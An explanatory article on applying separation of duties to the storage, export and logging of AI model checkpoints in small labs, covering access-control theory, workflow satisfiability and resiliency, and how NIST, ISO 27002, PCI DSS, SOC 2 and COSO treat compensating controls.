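# Separation of duties over model checkpoints in small AI labs

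## The duties around a model checkpoint

Separation of duties requires at least a stated number of people to share the steps of a sensitive task, so that nobody can complete it alone. Banks and armies used the rule, sometimes under the name "two-man rule", long before anyone applied it to computers. It is useful to an AI lab because the lab's most valuable property is often a set of files, which one person with the right access can copy, change or erase in an afternoon. The rule is hard to apply in a lab of a few researchers, because the people who build the model also train, run and store it, and there may be nobody else to do the other part of a task.

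### Weights, checkpoints, permissions and roles

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during or after training. It often also holds the training state, the extra data the training program needs to resume where it stopped. Labs save checkpoints at intervals throughout a run, partly to limit the work lost in a crash, so training one model produces a series of checkpoints.

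Arcee AI, a San Francisco lab, published one such file, Trinity-Large-TrueBase, in January 2026. VentureBeat reported that it is a snapshot of the company's model Trinity Large, taken after the model had processed 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which language models read text. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) puts the full pre-training at 17 trillion tokens and the model's size at 400 billion parameters, here meaning weights. The loading instructions on Arcee AI's public download page, *Trinity Large Preview*, use two bytes per parameter, so the weights take up about 800 gigabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer them in about eleven minutes.

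*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as permission to read a file as opposed to permission to write to it. The permissions that matter for a checkpoint are reading (which includes copying), writing, deleting, and changing the rules about who may do any of these. A role is a named bundle of permissions, such as "training engineer" or "storage administrator". *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* (Li, Tripunitara and Bizri) explains that in the dominant kind of access system, people get permissions by joining roles. It also points out that if one role carries every permission a task needs, no rule about who may belong to which roles will divide that task. In a small lab, the "researcher" role easily becomes such a role.

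Separation of duties differs from the better-known principle of least privilege, which gives each person only the permissions their job requires. Least privilege removes little access when everyone's job covers nearly everything. Separation of duties changes the jobs themselves, which is an immediate burden for a small lab.

### From two keys to four duties

Saltzer and Schroeder traced the computing form of the idea to a 1973 remark by Roger Needham that a mechanism needing two keys is more robust and flexible than one needing a single key. They explained that once the mechanism is locked, the two keys can go to different people, organizations or programs, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise what it protects. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people both give the correct command. They called the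 principle separation of privilege, and Li and colleagues believe the passage is its first appearance in the computer security literature.

In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson extended the idea from locks to office procedure. Their example, which Li and colleagues retell, is purchasing goods. Someone places the order, someone matches the invoice to the order, someone confirms that the goods arrived and match the invoice, and someone authorizes the payment. The first and last steps form a duty conflict, which means that one person may not perform both on the same task, because that person could order goods and release the money for them unchecked.

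Clark and Wilson also gave a reason why duties have to be divided between people. A computer cannot see whether the crates in the warehouse match its records, so a firm checks this indirectly by having different people carry out the different steps. The argument applies only partly to a checkpoint, because a checkpoint is itself computer data. Software can establish on its own whether the file has changed since last week. It is much harder for software to establish whether the person who asked for a copy had a good reason, or what the recipient intends to do with it. Those judgments are what justify involving a second person.

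Accountants commonly divide the handling of an asset into four duties and try to assign them to different people. Authorizing means approving a transaction, custody means holding the asset, recording means writing down what happened to it, and reconciling means comparing the record with the asset or with what somebody approved. OpenStax's *8.3 Describe Internal Controls within an Organization*, a chapter of an introductory accounting textbook, gives the standard reason for separating custody from recording, which is that an employee with both duties could take income and hide the theft with an entry in the books. It also gives the example of an imaginary yogurt shop where an employee orders one box of piecrusts too many, receives the delivery alone and takes the extra box home at the shop's expense.

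| Duty | In a shop | Around a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Authorizing | One person signs the check that another person wrote | Someone agrees that a named checkpoint may go to a named place for a stated purpose |
| Custody | The cashier holds the cash drawer | Someone controls the storage and the encryption keys |
| Recording | A different employee enters the payment in the accounts | The storage service writes an access log: which account read, wrote or deleted which file, and when |
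| Reconciling | A supervisor counts the drawer again and compares the two counts | Someone compares the access log with the list of approved copies and follows up every entry that has no approval |

Suppose a researcher wants to send a checkpoint to an outside firm for testing. A colleague approves the copy and records the file, the recipient and the date access ends. A person who controls the storage then gives the firm access to that file only. The log records the firm's download, and at the end of the week somebody else matches that entry to the approval. If the log also shows a second download to an unapproved address, the checker will find no matching approval and the lab will have something to investigate.

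The accountant's scheme changes in two ways when applied to checkpoints. First, a program keeps the records instead of a clerk, but somebody still decides whether it runs and where its output goes, so in practice the recording duty belongs to whoever can switch off or edit the log. Second, a count reveals missing cash, but a thief can copy a checkpoint and leave the original unchanged. Inspecting the file won't reveal the theft, so reconciliation has to rely entirely on the log. Saltzer and Schroeder described the difficulty of detecting computer break-ins in 1975, using the comparison of a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A burglar has to damage the cabinet, which alerts the owner, but a computer break-in usually causes no physical damage and a skilled intruder can remove the traces.

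### Four harms

Saltzer and Schroeder reported that security specialists sort violations into unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification of it, and denial of its use to people entitled to it. Three of the possible harms to a checkpoint fit these categories. Theft of a copy is unauthorized release. Tampering is unauthorized modification, whether someone alters the weights or replaces the checkpoint the lab tested with another. Accidental deletion denies the lab the use of its checkpoint, and can happen when a researcher clearing storage space removes the wrong directory.

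A stolen account can be used to carry out the other three. An outsider who obtains a researcher's login can do whatever that researcher's permissions allow, and the requests look exactly like the researcher's own. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the biggest complication in a shared system is that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. A stolen account creates a similar complication because the system treats an outsider as a legitimate user.

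Dividing a task between two people protects most directly against stolen accounts and insiders acting alone. If one person must request a checkpoint export and another must approve it, neither a thief with a single login nor a resentful employee can export the checkpoint alone. The same arrangement stops one person from tampering with a checkpoint, provided that it also covers overwriting checkpoints and choosing which one to release. It helps less against accidental deletion, because the second person may approve the request without checking the directory name. A backup that the same mistake cannot delete is better protection.

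Two people who conspire will get past the approval step, and so will an intruder who holds both their logins. Someone may also be able to copy the weights without going through approval at all. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, complete mediation, requires a system to check every access to every object. This is hard to do for checkpoints because a training job has to load the weights to continue training them. Anyone whose code runs inside that job can therefore read the weights and may be able to write them somewhere else without requesting an export. A lab that guards its export procedure but lets every researcher run unreviewed code on the training machines leaves this path open.

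It also matters which duties the lab divides. Authorizing and custody come before the harm, while recording and reconciling come after it. Late discovery is tolerable for tampering and deletion as long as the lab can restore a clean copy, but it helps little after a theft. Saltzer and Schroeder mention the suggestion that a reliable record of a compromise can sometimes replace prevention. In their example, an army that knows the enemy has its tactical plan draws up another, which makes the stolen one worthless. Stolen weights, however, work as well as before even if the lab trains a new model. A lab that keeps its weights private therefore gets more from a divided approval than from a diligent weekly review of the log, if it can staff only one of them.

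### Small labs with large models

A company with few staff can produce a very large model. Arcee had 30 employees, according to VentureBeat, when it released Trinity Large after a 33-day pre-training run that cost about $20 million. The technical report by Sirovatka and colleagues names 16 authors from Arcee, 7 from Prime Intellect, which Arcee lists as its compute partner, and a team from the data supplier DatologyAI. The author list suggests that the group around such a model can be small and that some of its members may work for other companies, though it doesn't show who had access to the files.

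Arcee publishes its weights under a license that lets anyone use and modify them, so the theft of a finished Trinity checkpoint would do it little harm. Before release the company had more to lose. Arcee AI's *The Trinity Manifesto* announced during the run that Trinity Large was training on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips and would arrive in January 2026. The run took roughly 40 percent of the company's total capital, which VentureBeat reported as just under $50 million. If a deletion had reached every copy in the final week, a second run would have been hard to pay for. A hidden alteration in the published file would have reached everyone who used the model, including users of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. The preview version handled over 80.6 billion tokens there on peak days such as March 1, 2026, according to VentureBeat.

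Magic, another San Francisco company, is in the opposite position, because it had not yet released its new model when it described it in September 2026. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) claims that Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about one-fiftieth of the computation, for around $0.5 million. The claim is Magic's own and rests on how well each model predicts text that Magic held back from its own training, including private code that outsiders cannot inspect. An outside firm that Magic brought in verified the figures for the rival models. Magic also estimates that a model as good as its larger run, which cost about $4 million, would cost over $100 million by DeepSeek's method. If that is even roughly right, a stolen checkpoint would be worth far more to the thief than the lab spent on training it.

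Magic describes itself as probably the smallest team in the world that trains trillion-parameter models, but gives no number. The company's last headcount, in *100M Token Context Windows* (2024), was 23 people, with the post of Head of Security still open. By mid-2026, Built In's directory entry *Magic (magic.dev)* listed 47 employees and another directory, TrueUp, listed 80, so the company's present size is uncertain. Magic's *Software Engineer* advertises an infrastructure job that might include building storage systems, supporting the training teams, and investigating security incidents. In accounting terms, the job combines custody with some reconciling. The advertisement does not settle what permissions the person eventually receives, but it shows how naturally a small company can combine the two duties in one job.

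Small businesses have long faced this problem. OpenStax notes that a small staff may leave one owner or manager in full control, and that an owner in charge of every function knows enough to monitor them all closely. That is reasonable reassurance for a yogurt shop but less so for a lab, where a founder's login is as easy to steal as anyone's and a founder can also delete the wrong directory.

### A lab of five researchers

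In a hypothetical lab, five researchers train a model and keep its weights private. All five write and run training code. Two of them also administer the cloud account, so they create the logins, set the storage access rules and control the encryption keys. Nobody works on security full time.

Nobody in this lab authorizes anything, and a researcher who wants a copy of a checkpoint just makes one. The two administrators officially have custody of the checkpoints, but in practice all five people do, because everyone has standing access, which is permission held all the time rather than only for a particular task. The cloud provider's software writes the access log. Either administrator can change the log's settings, and nobody reads it.

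Saltzer and Schroeder proposed testing such arrangements by asking, "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" The answer depends on whether O'Hara has access now, can change the rules for the file, or can change who may change those rules. Three of the five researchers can already read every checkpoint, so for them the answer is yes at the first step. The two administrators can do all three, and either could quietly reverse any separation the lab introduced, just as a sole administrator could. An intruder who could choose a login would choose one of theirs. Assigning the four duties to different people would take four of the five researchers, and those four would still be writing code that loads the weights.

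## How many people a separated task needs

A lab does not need a different person for every duty. Li and colleagues point out that in the purchasing example, the employee who places an order might also record the invoice, if somebody else authorizes the payment. A lab can combine duties in the same way. How many people it needs depends on which duties conflict, and on who can perform each one and is at work that day.

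### A rule about groups of people

Li and colleagues define the rule by a list of permissions and a number, k. The list contains every permission that a sensitive task needs. The policy holds if no k − 1 people together have all the permissions on the list. In symbols, for every choice of k − 1 people u₁ to uₖ₋₁,

permissions(u₁) ∪ … ∪ permissions(uₖ₋₁) ⊉ {p₁, …, pₙ}

where p₁ to pₙ are the permissions on the list, and k is at least 2 and at most n. With k = 2, nobody can complete the task alone. With k = 3, no two people can complete it between them.

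A firm with three employees can still fail a policy that requires at least three people to complete a purchase. In an example from Li and colleagues, Alice can confirm deliveries and authorize payments, Bob can place orders and record invoices, and Carl can only place orders. The firm fails the policy because Alice and Bob can complete a purchase without Carl.

The definition contains only a prohibition, so a policy can satisfy it even if nobody is able to do the task. If a lab has fewer than k people, the policy holds only if the whole staff together lacks a permission the task requires, which makes the task impossible. Two founders who adopt a three-person rule for exporting checkpoints must either break the rule or stop exporting.

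The list of permissions matters as much as k. Suppose a lab lists four permissions for an export (requesting it, approving it, executing it and reviewing the log afterwards) and sets k = 2. A researcher who has every permission except reviewing the log complies with this policy but can still export the weights alone. To prevent that, the lab has to apply k = 2 to only approving and executing. A two-person policy on just two permissions amounts to a duty conflict. Li and colleagues require three people for the whole purchase, in addition to the conflict between ordering and paying.

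### Roles as a means to the policy

Access systems usually enforce such a policy through mutually exclusive roles, which no one person may hold together. Li and colleagues distinguish the policy, which is the lab's objective, from the ban on combining roles, which is only a means to it. For example, a lab might forbid anyone to be both "exporter" and "approver", then a year later give the exporter role the right to approve exports to get through a busy week. The software would detect no violation because nobody holds both roles, but every exporter could now export checkpoints alone.

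Some systems have a weaker ban, which only stops a person from using both roles in the same login session. Li and colleagues show that this doesn't separate duties. Someone can do half the task as exporter, log out, then log back in as approver and finish it. The American standard for role-based access nevertheless calls this weaker ban "dynamic separation of duty", so a small lab that buys a product with that feature should test what it does.

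Even a sound division of permissions can fail over time. Li and colleagues give the case of Bob, who places an order, loses the permission to order and then gains the permission to authorize payments. He can now authorize payment for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. In a five-person lab where people change roles every few months, someone could easily end up able to approve their own pending export request in the same way.

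A lab can avoid Bob's problem by recording who performed each step of each export and refusing to let one person perform two conflicting steps of the same export. *Enforcement of entailment constraints in distributed service-based business processes* (Hummer, Gaubatz and colleagues, 2013) uses a hospital example to distinguish this per-case rule from a permanent one. A permanent rule keeps two tasks apart for all patients, while a per-case rule only requires that, for any one patient, different physicians retrieve the critical history and give the expert opinion. The physician who gives the opinion can retrieve the history for the next patient. The per-case rule suits a small lab better, because a researcher who requests one export can approve a colleague's export the next day.

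### Whether anyone can finish the task

Rules that require different people for different steps can leave nobody eligible to finish the work. Computer scientists use the term workflow satisfiability problem for the problem of deciding whether every step can be assigned to someone who may perform it, without breaking any constraint. Crampton, Gutin and colleagues (2015), in *The bi-objective workflow satisfiability problem and workflow resiliency*, call any assignment of people to steps a plan. A plan is valid if it meets both conditions.

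Their example is a purchase with six steps and eight employees. A valid plan exists when everyone is present. Then they add a rule that the person who countersigns the delivery note may not approve the payment, and two particular employees are away. Only one of the remaining six may do either of those steps, and the rule bars that person from doing both, so the purchase cannot go through.

dos Santos and Ranise (2017), in *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems*, describe the choice that an administrator then faces. The administrator can give somebody extra permissions, which defeats the original policy, or cancel the task, which stops the business. They argue that it is better to find such dead ends in advance. For a lab, that means checking the export rules before the evening when a tester is waiting for a checkpoint and the only approver is on a plane.

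### Exporting a checkpoint

When anyone in the lab may perform any step, a drawing can be used to find the size of the smallest possible team. Each dot in the drawing is a step, and a line joins every two steps that conflict. Each person has a colour, and each dot takes the colour of the person who performs that step. The plan respects every conflict if no line joins two dots of the same colour. The size of the smallest team is therefore the smallest number of colours that meets this condition, called the drawing's chromatic number.

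Take again the export of a checkpoint to an outside tester, with its four steps: request (R), approve (A), execute (E), which means giving the tester access, and review the log (L). A lab might begin with four conflicts:

- RA: the person who requests the export may not approve it.
- AE: the person who approves it may not execute it.
- EL: the person who executes it may not review the log.
- LR: the person who reviews the log may not have made the request.

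Two people can cover the four duties without either of them holding two that conflict. One person requests and executes, while the other approves and reviews the log. Requesting and executing don't conflict, because someone else approves the request before it is executed.

This arrangement lets the approver review their own approvals. If they approve a copy to the wrong address, the log entry will match the approval and they will pass it on review. A lab that wants to catch this adds the conflict AL. Approving, reviewing and requesting then all conflict with one another, so the task needs three people. It doesn't need a fourth, because the requester can still execute.

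The lab also has to decide who may change the access rules (C). Most exports don't require a change, but someone always has the power to make one and could use it to bypass the other steps. If C conflicts with each of the other four steps, the task needs a fourth person, who does nothing else on that export. The drawing then has five dots and nine lines.

The table gives the fewest conflicts that a team of each size must break under each set of rules.

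| People | RA, AE, EL and LR | The same four and AL | Those five and the four conflicts of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two people cannot respect all five conflicts among R, A, E and L. If they give up only one, it has to be AL, the conflict between approving and reviewing. In the drawing, approving, reviewing and requesting form a triangle of conflicts, and so do approving, reviewing and executing. Two people can cover a triangle only if one of them does two of its tasks, and AL is the only conflict that belongs to both triangles.

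An outsider can save the two founders from making that concession by taking over either the approval or the log review. If the outsider takes over the request or the execution instead, the three remaining tasks still need three people. The log review is the better one to hand over, because an outside approver would delay every urgent copy, whereas a reviewer can work at the end of the week and needs only the log and the list of approvals.

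Businesses originally wanted to know the smallest team that could complete a task so that they could cut costs. Crampton and colleagues add that this number is useful where a smaller group improves security. That applies to checkpoints, since each extra person with permissions adds a login that an attacker could steal. A lab therefore has reason to give permissions only to as many people as its conflicting duties require, plus enough to cover absences.

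### When people are away

Suppose a lab wants at least k people to take part in an export and also wants to be able to export when any t people are away. If the lab has n people, the n − t who remain must number at least k, so n must be at least k + t. Each absence the lab wants to tolerate adds one person. With C included, the export needs four people, so a lab of five can still export when any one person is away.

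Li, Wang and Tripunitara (2009), in *Resiliency policies in access control*, combined protection against fraud and absence in a single policy. The two aims conflict because protecting against fraud limits what a small group can do, but when people are absent, those who remain must still be able to finish the job.

Adding one person per absence works when the absences last for the whole task. *Results in Workflow Resiliency* (Fong, 2018) describes this case and two harsher ones as games between a planner, who assigns people to steps, and an opponent, who removes people. In the static game, which suits a task of a few minutes, the opponent removes up to t people before the task begins. In the decremental game, which suits a task that takes much of a day, the opponent can spread the removals over the task, but nobody returns. In the dynamic game, which suits a task of several days, people come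 back and the opponent can then remove others, as long as no more than t are away at once.

An export can easily take several days to complete if the lab reviews its log weekly. With the five conflicts among R, A, E and L, and one person away at a time, four people are enough in the static and decremental games, but the dynamic game needs five. For example, suppose a lab of four has Ines request a copy on Monday and Jonas approve it. Ines is ill on Tuesday, so Karim executes it. Each of the three has now done a step that conflicts with reviewing the log, so only Lena can review it. If Ines is back on Friday but Lena is on leave, the review has to wait. A lab can usually tolerate a late log review, so this may not justify a fifth person, whereas a late approval delays the whole export.

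Absences hold up exports more often when duties are permanently assigned. Suppose an export needs four different people, and each person is away one working day in twenty, independently of the others. If the lab has permanently assigned the duties to four named people, all four are present on about 81 percent of days. If any of five people can take any duty, at least four are present on about 98 percent of days. The lab gets this improvement by hiring one more person and applying its conflict rules to each export separately.

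Crampton and colleagues use probabilities of absence in a similar way to choose between plans. In their six-step purchase, each of the eight employees has a 1 to 7 percent chance of being away. The most dependable plan that follows all the rules has at least an 86 percent chance of completion. If the planner may break one rule, that chance rises to at least 90 percent. Strict compliance makes completion less likely in that example, and a lab under deadline pressure will likewise be tempted to break a rule.

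### Competent people

So far we have assumed that anyone can perform any step, which is seldom true even in a small lab. In the hypothetical lab of five researchers, only two administer the cloud account, and we assume that only they can execute an export or change the access rules. When everyone is present, the lab can respect all nine conflicts. One administrator executes the export, the other is responsible for the rules, one of the remaining researchers approves the copy, and another reviews the log.

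If one administrator is away, the plan fails, because the other would have to execute the export and also be responsible for the rules, which violates the conflict rule between E and C. The lab can therefore lose only one of the three people who are not administrators, rather than any one person, as we would expect based on head count alone. At the same absence rate as before, the lab has the people it needs on about 90 percent of days, compared with 98 percent when anyone could do any task.

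The lab can cover an administrator's absence by training a third administrator, but not by hiring a sixth researcher. It has to weigh an occasional delay against permanently having another account that can change the access rules. For a lab that exports a checkpoint once a month, the delay is probably the smaller problem.

Li and Wang, in *Beyond Separation of Duty*, built an algebra for rules of this sort, which specify who the people must be as well as how many there must be. One operator, written ⊗, demands different people for the two parts that it joins. Thus "All ⊗ All ⊗ All" means any three different people. Another, written ⊙, lets the same person satisfy both parts. The rule for an export with the five conflicts among R, A, E and L could read

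(Requester ⊙ Administrator) ⊗ Approver ⊗ Log reviewer

where each word stands for a set of people with that qualification. The requester may also be the administrator who executes the copy, but the approver and the log reviewer must be two further people.

The choice of operator can change how many people a task needs. Li and Wang describe an organization of six people in which Doris is a manager, an accountant and a treasurer. A rule that joins these three posts with ⊙ seems to require three people, but Doris can satisfy it alone. People in small labs often hold several posts too. If a lab's founder is also head of research, head of infrastructure and security lead, a policy that names those three posts can still let the founder do the whole task alone.

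The qualifications for each role also have to reflect whether a person can do the job. An approver who does not know what the tester could do with the checkpoint has no basis for refusing, and a reviewer who cannot read a cloud provider's access log will not notice the entry that matters. The algebra can express the requirement that an approver belong to a certain group, but the lab has to decide who is qualified to join it. A lab of five may have only two people who could sensibly approve an export.

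### The least bad plan

A lab that cannot satisfy all its rules still has to divide the work. Crampton and colleagues propose looking for the plan that does the least damage. They give each plan one penalty that rises when a step goes to somebody who is not supposed to perform it, and another that rises when the plan breaks a constraint, such as a rule that two steps must go to different people. They call this a bi-objective problem because the goal is to keep both penalties low.

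The lab with an absent administrator has this choice. It can let the remaining administrator both execute the export and be responsible for the rules, even though those duties conflict. Or it can temporarily allow another researcher to execute the export, which keeps the conflicting duties separate but puts an unpractised person in charge of the storage. Crampton and colleagues note that an organization usually sets its own list of who may do what, whereas the law may dictate some constraints. In that case the organization can choose, from the plans that break no constraint, the one that departs least from its own list.

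The conflicts also need weights, because some matter more than others. In the purchasing example, Crampton and colleagues give ten times as much weight to letting one person create and approve an order as to letting different people create the order and sign for the goods. A two-person lab that faces all nine conflicts of the export has to break at least three, and weights help it choose among the four ways of breaking exactly three.

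The table compares them for a system in which software blocks an export until the approver agrees and the person who can change the access rules cannot alter the log.

| One founder | The other founder | Broken conflicts | Who can export alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, E | A, L, C | AL, AC, LC | The approver, by changing the rules; nobody else reads the log |
| R, E, C | A, L | RC, EC, AL | The requester, by changing the rules; the approver reads the log |
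| R, E, L | A, C | RL, EL, AC | The approver, by changing the rules; the requester reads the log |
| R, E, A | L, C | RA, AE, LC | Both; nobody else reads the log when the reviewer does it |

The person who can change the rules can always export alone. A sensible division therefore has the other founder review the log and prevents that founder from exporting without approval. Two of the divisions do this, one where the requester also changes the rules and one where the requester also reviews the log.

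Weights can capture the difference. Suppose that breaking RA, AE or LC adds ten points to a plan's score, where lower is better, because RA and AE guard the approval and LC guards the only check on the person who changes the rules. Breaking any other conflict adds one point. The four rows of the table then score 12, 3, 3 and 30. These weights are invented, and a small lab has no record of past thefts from which to estimate better ones. But the same two plans score lowest whenever those three conflicts share one weight and the rest share a lower one, so the lab only needs to agree on which conflicts matter most.

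An outside log reviewer helps here too. One founder requests and executes, the other approves and changes the rules, and the outsider reads the log. This plan breaks only AC and has a penalty of one point. The founder who changes the rules can still get around the approval, but the outsider will see it in the log.

### How far the model goes

Fong reports that workflow satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large case. He also proves that checking static resiliency is, on standard assumptions, harder still. Neither result is a practical obstacle for a lab of five, because five people can share out five steps in only 3,125 ways, and a computer can check them all in well under a second. Crampton and colleagues reduce the work further by grouping the steps before assigning people to the groups, since there are only 52 ways to group five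 steps. Li and colleagues note that their definition is also easy to check when k is small. With k = 4, a lab of five need only check the ten possible groups of three people.

The research is mostly about large organizations. In the test cases that Crampton and colleagues generated, ten staff members were available for every step, along with ten outside consultants who could be used at a cost. A small lab may have as many steps as people, in which case it can easily search for a valid plan, but there may not be one.

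The model is less reliable within a step because it leaves out collusion and treats each account as a separate person. If two researchers share a password, or one person keeps a second account for administration, the software may count one person as two users.

Li and colleagues also assume that having one permission never lets a person gain another, but permission to change the access rules does. Giving only that permission to a fourth person satisfies the drawing with nine lines, but that person can use it to acquire the others. Four people are therefore enough only if the lab can stop or detect such a change by means the fourth person can't control.

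The other large omission is time, since the conflicts set no limit on how long an approval remains valid or how soon somebody must review the log. In 2017, dos Santos and Ranise listed time limits among the constraints that research still needed to address. A lab can satisfy all nine conflicts and still discover a theft three months late because the log reviewer, though the right person for the task, had not yet read the log.

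## Compensating controls and what auditors accept

A lab with too few people to separate duties as its rules require has to let someone perform conflicting duties. A customer or an auditor will then want to know how the lab handles the added risk. The usual answer is a compensating control, which is a safeguard that an organization uses when it cannot implement a required one and that reduces the same risk.

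### What makes a control compensating

The international guide ISO/IEC 27002, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), defines a control as a measure that maintains or modifies risk. A lock, a rule and a weekly meeting can all be controls. Whether a control is compensating depends on what it replaces and how well. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *compensating controls* includes only replacements that provide "equivalent or comparable protection".

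In the two-founder lab, one founder both approves exports and reviews the log. Paying an outsider to review the log instead would be a compensating control, because the outsider could catch a wrong address that the approver missed. Requiring longer passwords would be an ordinary extra safeguard, which may be worth having but doesn't address mistaken approvals. Writing down that one founder will approve and review throughout August would be a documented exception, which records the gap and its end date but doesn't reduce the risk. Deciding that a wrong approval is too unlikely to worry about would be risk acceptance.

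A lab that uses a compensating control often also needs to accept the risk that comes with it. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* explains how to adapt NIST's standard sets of controls to a particular organization. The organization picks a substitute from NIST's catalogue, or from elsewhere if the catalogue has nothing suitable. It explains why it could not carry out the original control and how the substitute meets the need. Then it assesses and accepts the risk of using the substitute. NIST also says that one missing control may need several substitutes, and that organizations should not use substitutes to avoid complying.

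The strictest written rules on compensating controls come from the payment card industry. PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, applies to companies that handle card data. It does not cover a lab's checkpoints, but the lab can borrow its method. Under PCI DSS, a compensating control must go "above and beyond" what the standard already requires for the same item. For example, a company must encrypt administrators' passwords before sending them over a network. Complex passwords and a lockout after failed guesses can't make up for missing encryption, because neither stops someone who intercepts a readable password, and the standard already requires both.

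Small labs can easily overlook that a compensating control must go beyond what their rules already require. If a lab's rules require a weekly log review, the lab can't offer that review to compensate for a missing approver, but a daily review might count.

### What the main texts allow

Several bodies publish rules that a customer or investor might mention to a small lab. NIST writes its catalogue of security controls for American federal agencies, and other organizations borrow from it. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 27002 explains how to carry out its controls. ISMS.online's *Control 5.3 Segregation of Duties* summarizes that guidance on separating duties. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a service company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The Committee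 of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) publishes guidance on internal control in companies, including a discussion of smaller ones.

| Rules | Is small size a reason? | What may replace separation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, control AC-5 | Yes, in a footnote | More frequent auditing, training for particular roles, or stricter screening of staff | A written reason, which a responsible official approves |
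| ISO/IEC 27002, control 5.3 | Yes, in the summary by ISMS.online | Monitoring, audit trails and supervision by managers | An entry in a list of the controls that the organization includes or excludes, with reasons |
| SOC 2 | The same criteria apply to every company | Controls that the company writes itself | Anything that convinces the auditor that the controls work |
| COSO | Yes, at length | Four kinds of review by managers | Management judges whether the reviews reduce the risk enough |
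| PCI DSS, from the PCI Security Standards Council | Only as part of a documented business or technical constraint | Controls with a similar level of defense that go beyond existing requirements | A worksheet, which an assessor checks every year |

The footnote in NIST's guidance matters because the control itself, AC-5, never mentions size. Under AC-5, an organization identifies and documents the duties it wants to separate, as the lab did for exports, then sets its access permissions to match. NIST does single out one conflict. Security staff who administer access should not also administer audit functions, so in a lab, whoever can change the access rules should not control the log.

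NIST publishes three baselines, or starting sets of controls, for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. Only the moderate and high baselines include AC-5. An organization rates confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, and the highest rating decides the baseline. A lab that rates the theft of its private weights as high-impact needs the high baseline, even if it could manage without the files for a week.

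Of NIST's three substitutes, only more frequent auditing could reveal what an intruder with a stolen login did to a checkpoint. Screening makes it less likely that the lab hires a thief, and training reduces mistakes, but neither would stop the intruder. NIST cautions that its baselines do not address insider threats or persistent, skilled attackers, and that organizations facing them will probably need more controls. One candidate is dual authorization, NIST's term for blocking an action, such as an export, until a second authorized person agrees. None of the baselines includes it, not even the high one.

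ISO's guidance is looser. According to *27002*, a set of notes on the standard, organizations that have difficulty separating duties "should" consider other controls, such as the three in the table. Omlex's *T3.2.4*, guidance on a different security standard, recommends the same three but adds that small entities should still separate duties as far as practicable. A lab therefore can't use its size as a general excuse. Five researchers may be unable to avoid all nine conflicts every day, but they can always have somebody other than the requester approve an export.

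A lab seeking ISO/IEC 27001 certification also has to record its decision about separation of duties in a Statement of Applicability. The Art of Service's *ISO 27001:2022 5.3* explains that the organization states there whether it includes or excludes the control, why, and how far it has implemented it. A five-person lab would find it hard to justify excluding the control altogether, since it can separate some duties. It would do better to include the control and describe the gaps and the compensating controls.

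COSO regards separation of duties as a way to reduce risk and "not an end in itself". Its four reviews by managers translate fairly well to a lab. A manager reads the full list of transactions, which in a lab are exports, and examines a few in detail, perhaps by asking for the agreement with the outside tester. The manager also periodically compares a count of the assets with the records and checks other people's reconciliations. A count cannot reveal a copied checkpoint, so the reviews of exports and reconciliations matter more.

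These reviews depend on a manager who did not carry out the transactions, but in a small lab the founder often carries them out. COSO acknowledges that a founder who knows the whole business can spot an odd entry in a report but can usually override controls too. Its remedies are an ethical culture, a channel for reporting wrongdoing, an internal audit function and a capable board. A five-person lab can't staff an internal audit function, and an anonymous report offers little protection when only four people could have written it. The board is the most realistic remedy, although COSO concedes that small entities have trouble attracting independent directors.

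COSO considers purchased software somewhat reassuring because employees of a small company generally lack the expertise to tamper with it. This offers little reassurance for a lab, because its researchers write training code as part of their job. Public companies in the United States are also subject to AS 2201, but that standard governs audits of controls over financial reporting, so it would rarely apply to a private lab's checkpoints.

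PCI DSS guidance on access lists separation of duties as a factor for companies to consider. Where one person has several functions, the guidance suggests dividing the work so that nobody controls a process from end to end without an independent check. For example, one person might configure a system while another approves the changes, which is possible even in a two-person lab.

A company that cannot meet a PCI DSS requirement must show a legitimate constraint before it may use a compensating control. Training slides by the PCI Security Standards Council rule out poor planning and business convenience as constraints. A five-person lab may therefore be unable to cite its size if it has had a year to train another administrator, and an urgent customer request may not qualify either. The council also offers a "customized approach" for companies that could comply but prefer to do something else.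 *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*, which announced further guidance in June 2026, reserves that approach for organizations with dedicated risk management functions, which few small labs have.

### What a SOC 2 report shows

A SOC 2 report gives an auditor's opinion on controls that the company itself describes. According to *SOC 2 compliance for startups and first-timers (part 2)*, a guide for practitioners, the company lists its controls and links each one to the AICPA criteria it addresses. The auditor confirms that the list covers all the criteria, may suggest improvements, and then gathers evidence that people do what the controls describe. The company can offer any evidence that convinces the auditor. The guide claims that PCI DSS, by contrast, requires companies to do things the standard's way, but PCI DSS also allows compensating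 controls.

This arrangement lets a company disclose a weak design and still receive a favorable opinion. Suppose a lab lists this control: "The head of infrastructure approves every checkpoint export before it takes place." The auditor checks ten exports and finds that each was approved beforehand. If the head of infrastructure also requested and executed six of those exports, the control worked as described but did not separate duties for those six. A careful auditor might object that the design does not meet the criteria, but the guide calls the criteria very abstract, so much depends on judgment. A customer who wants to know whether one person can take the weights has to read the descriptions of the controls as well as the opinion.

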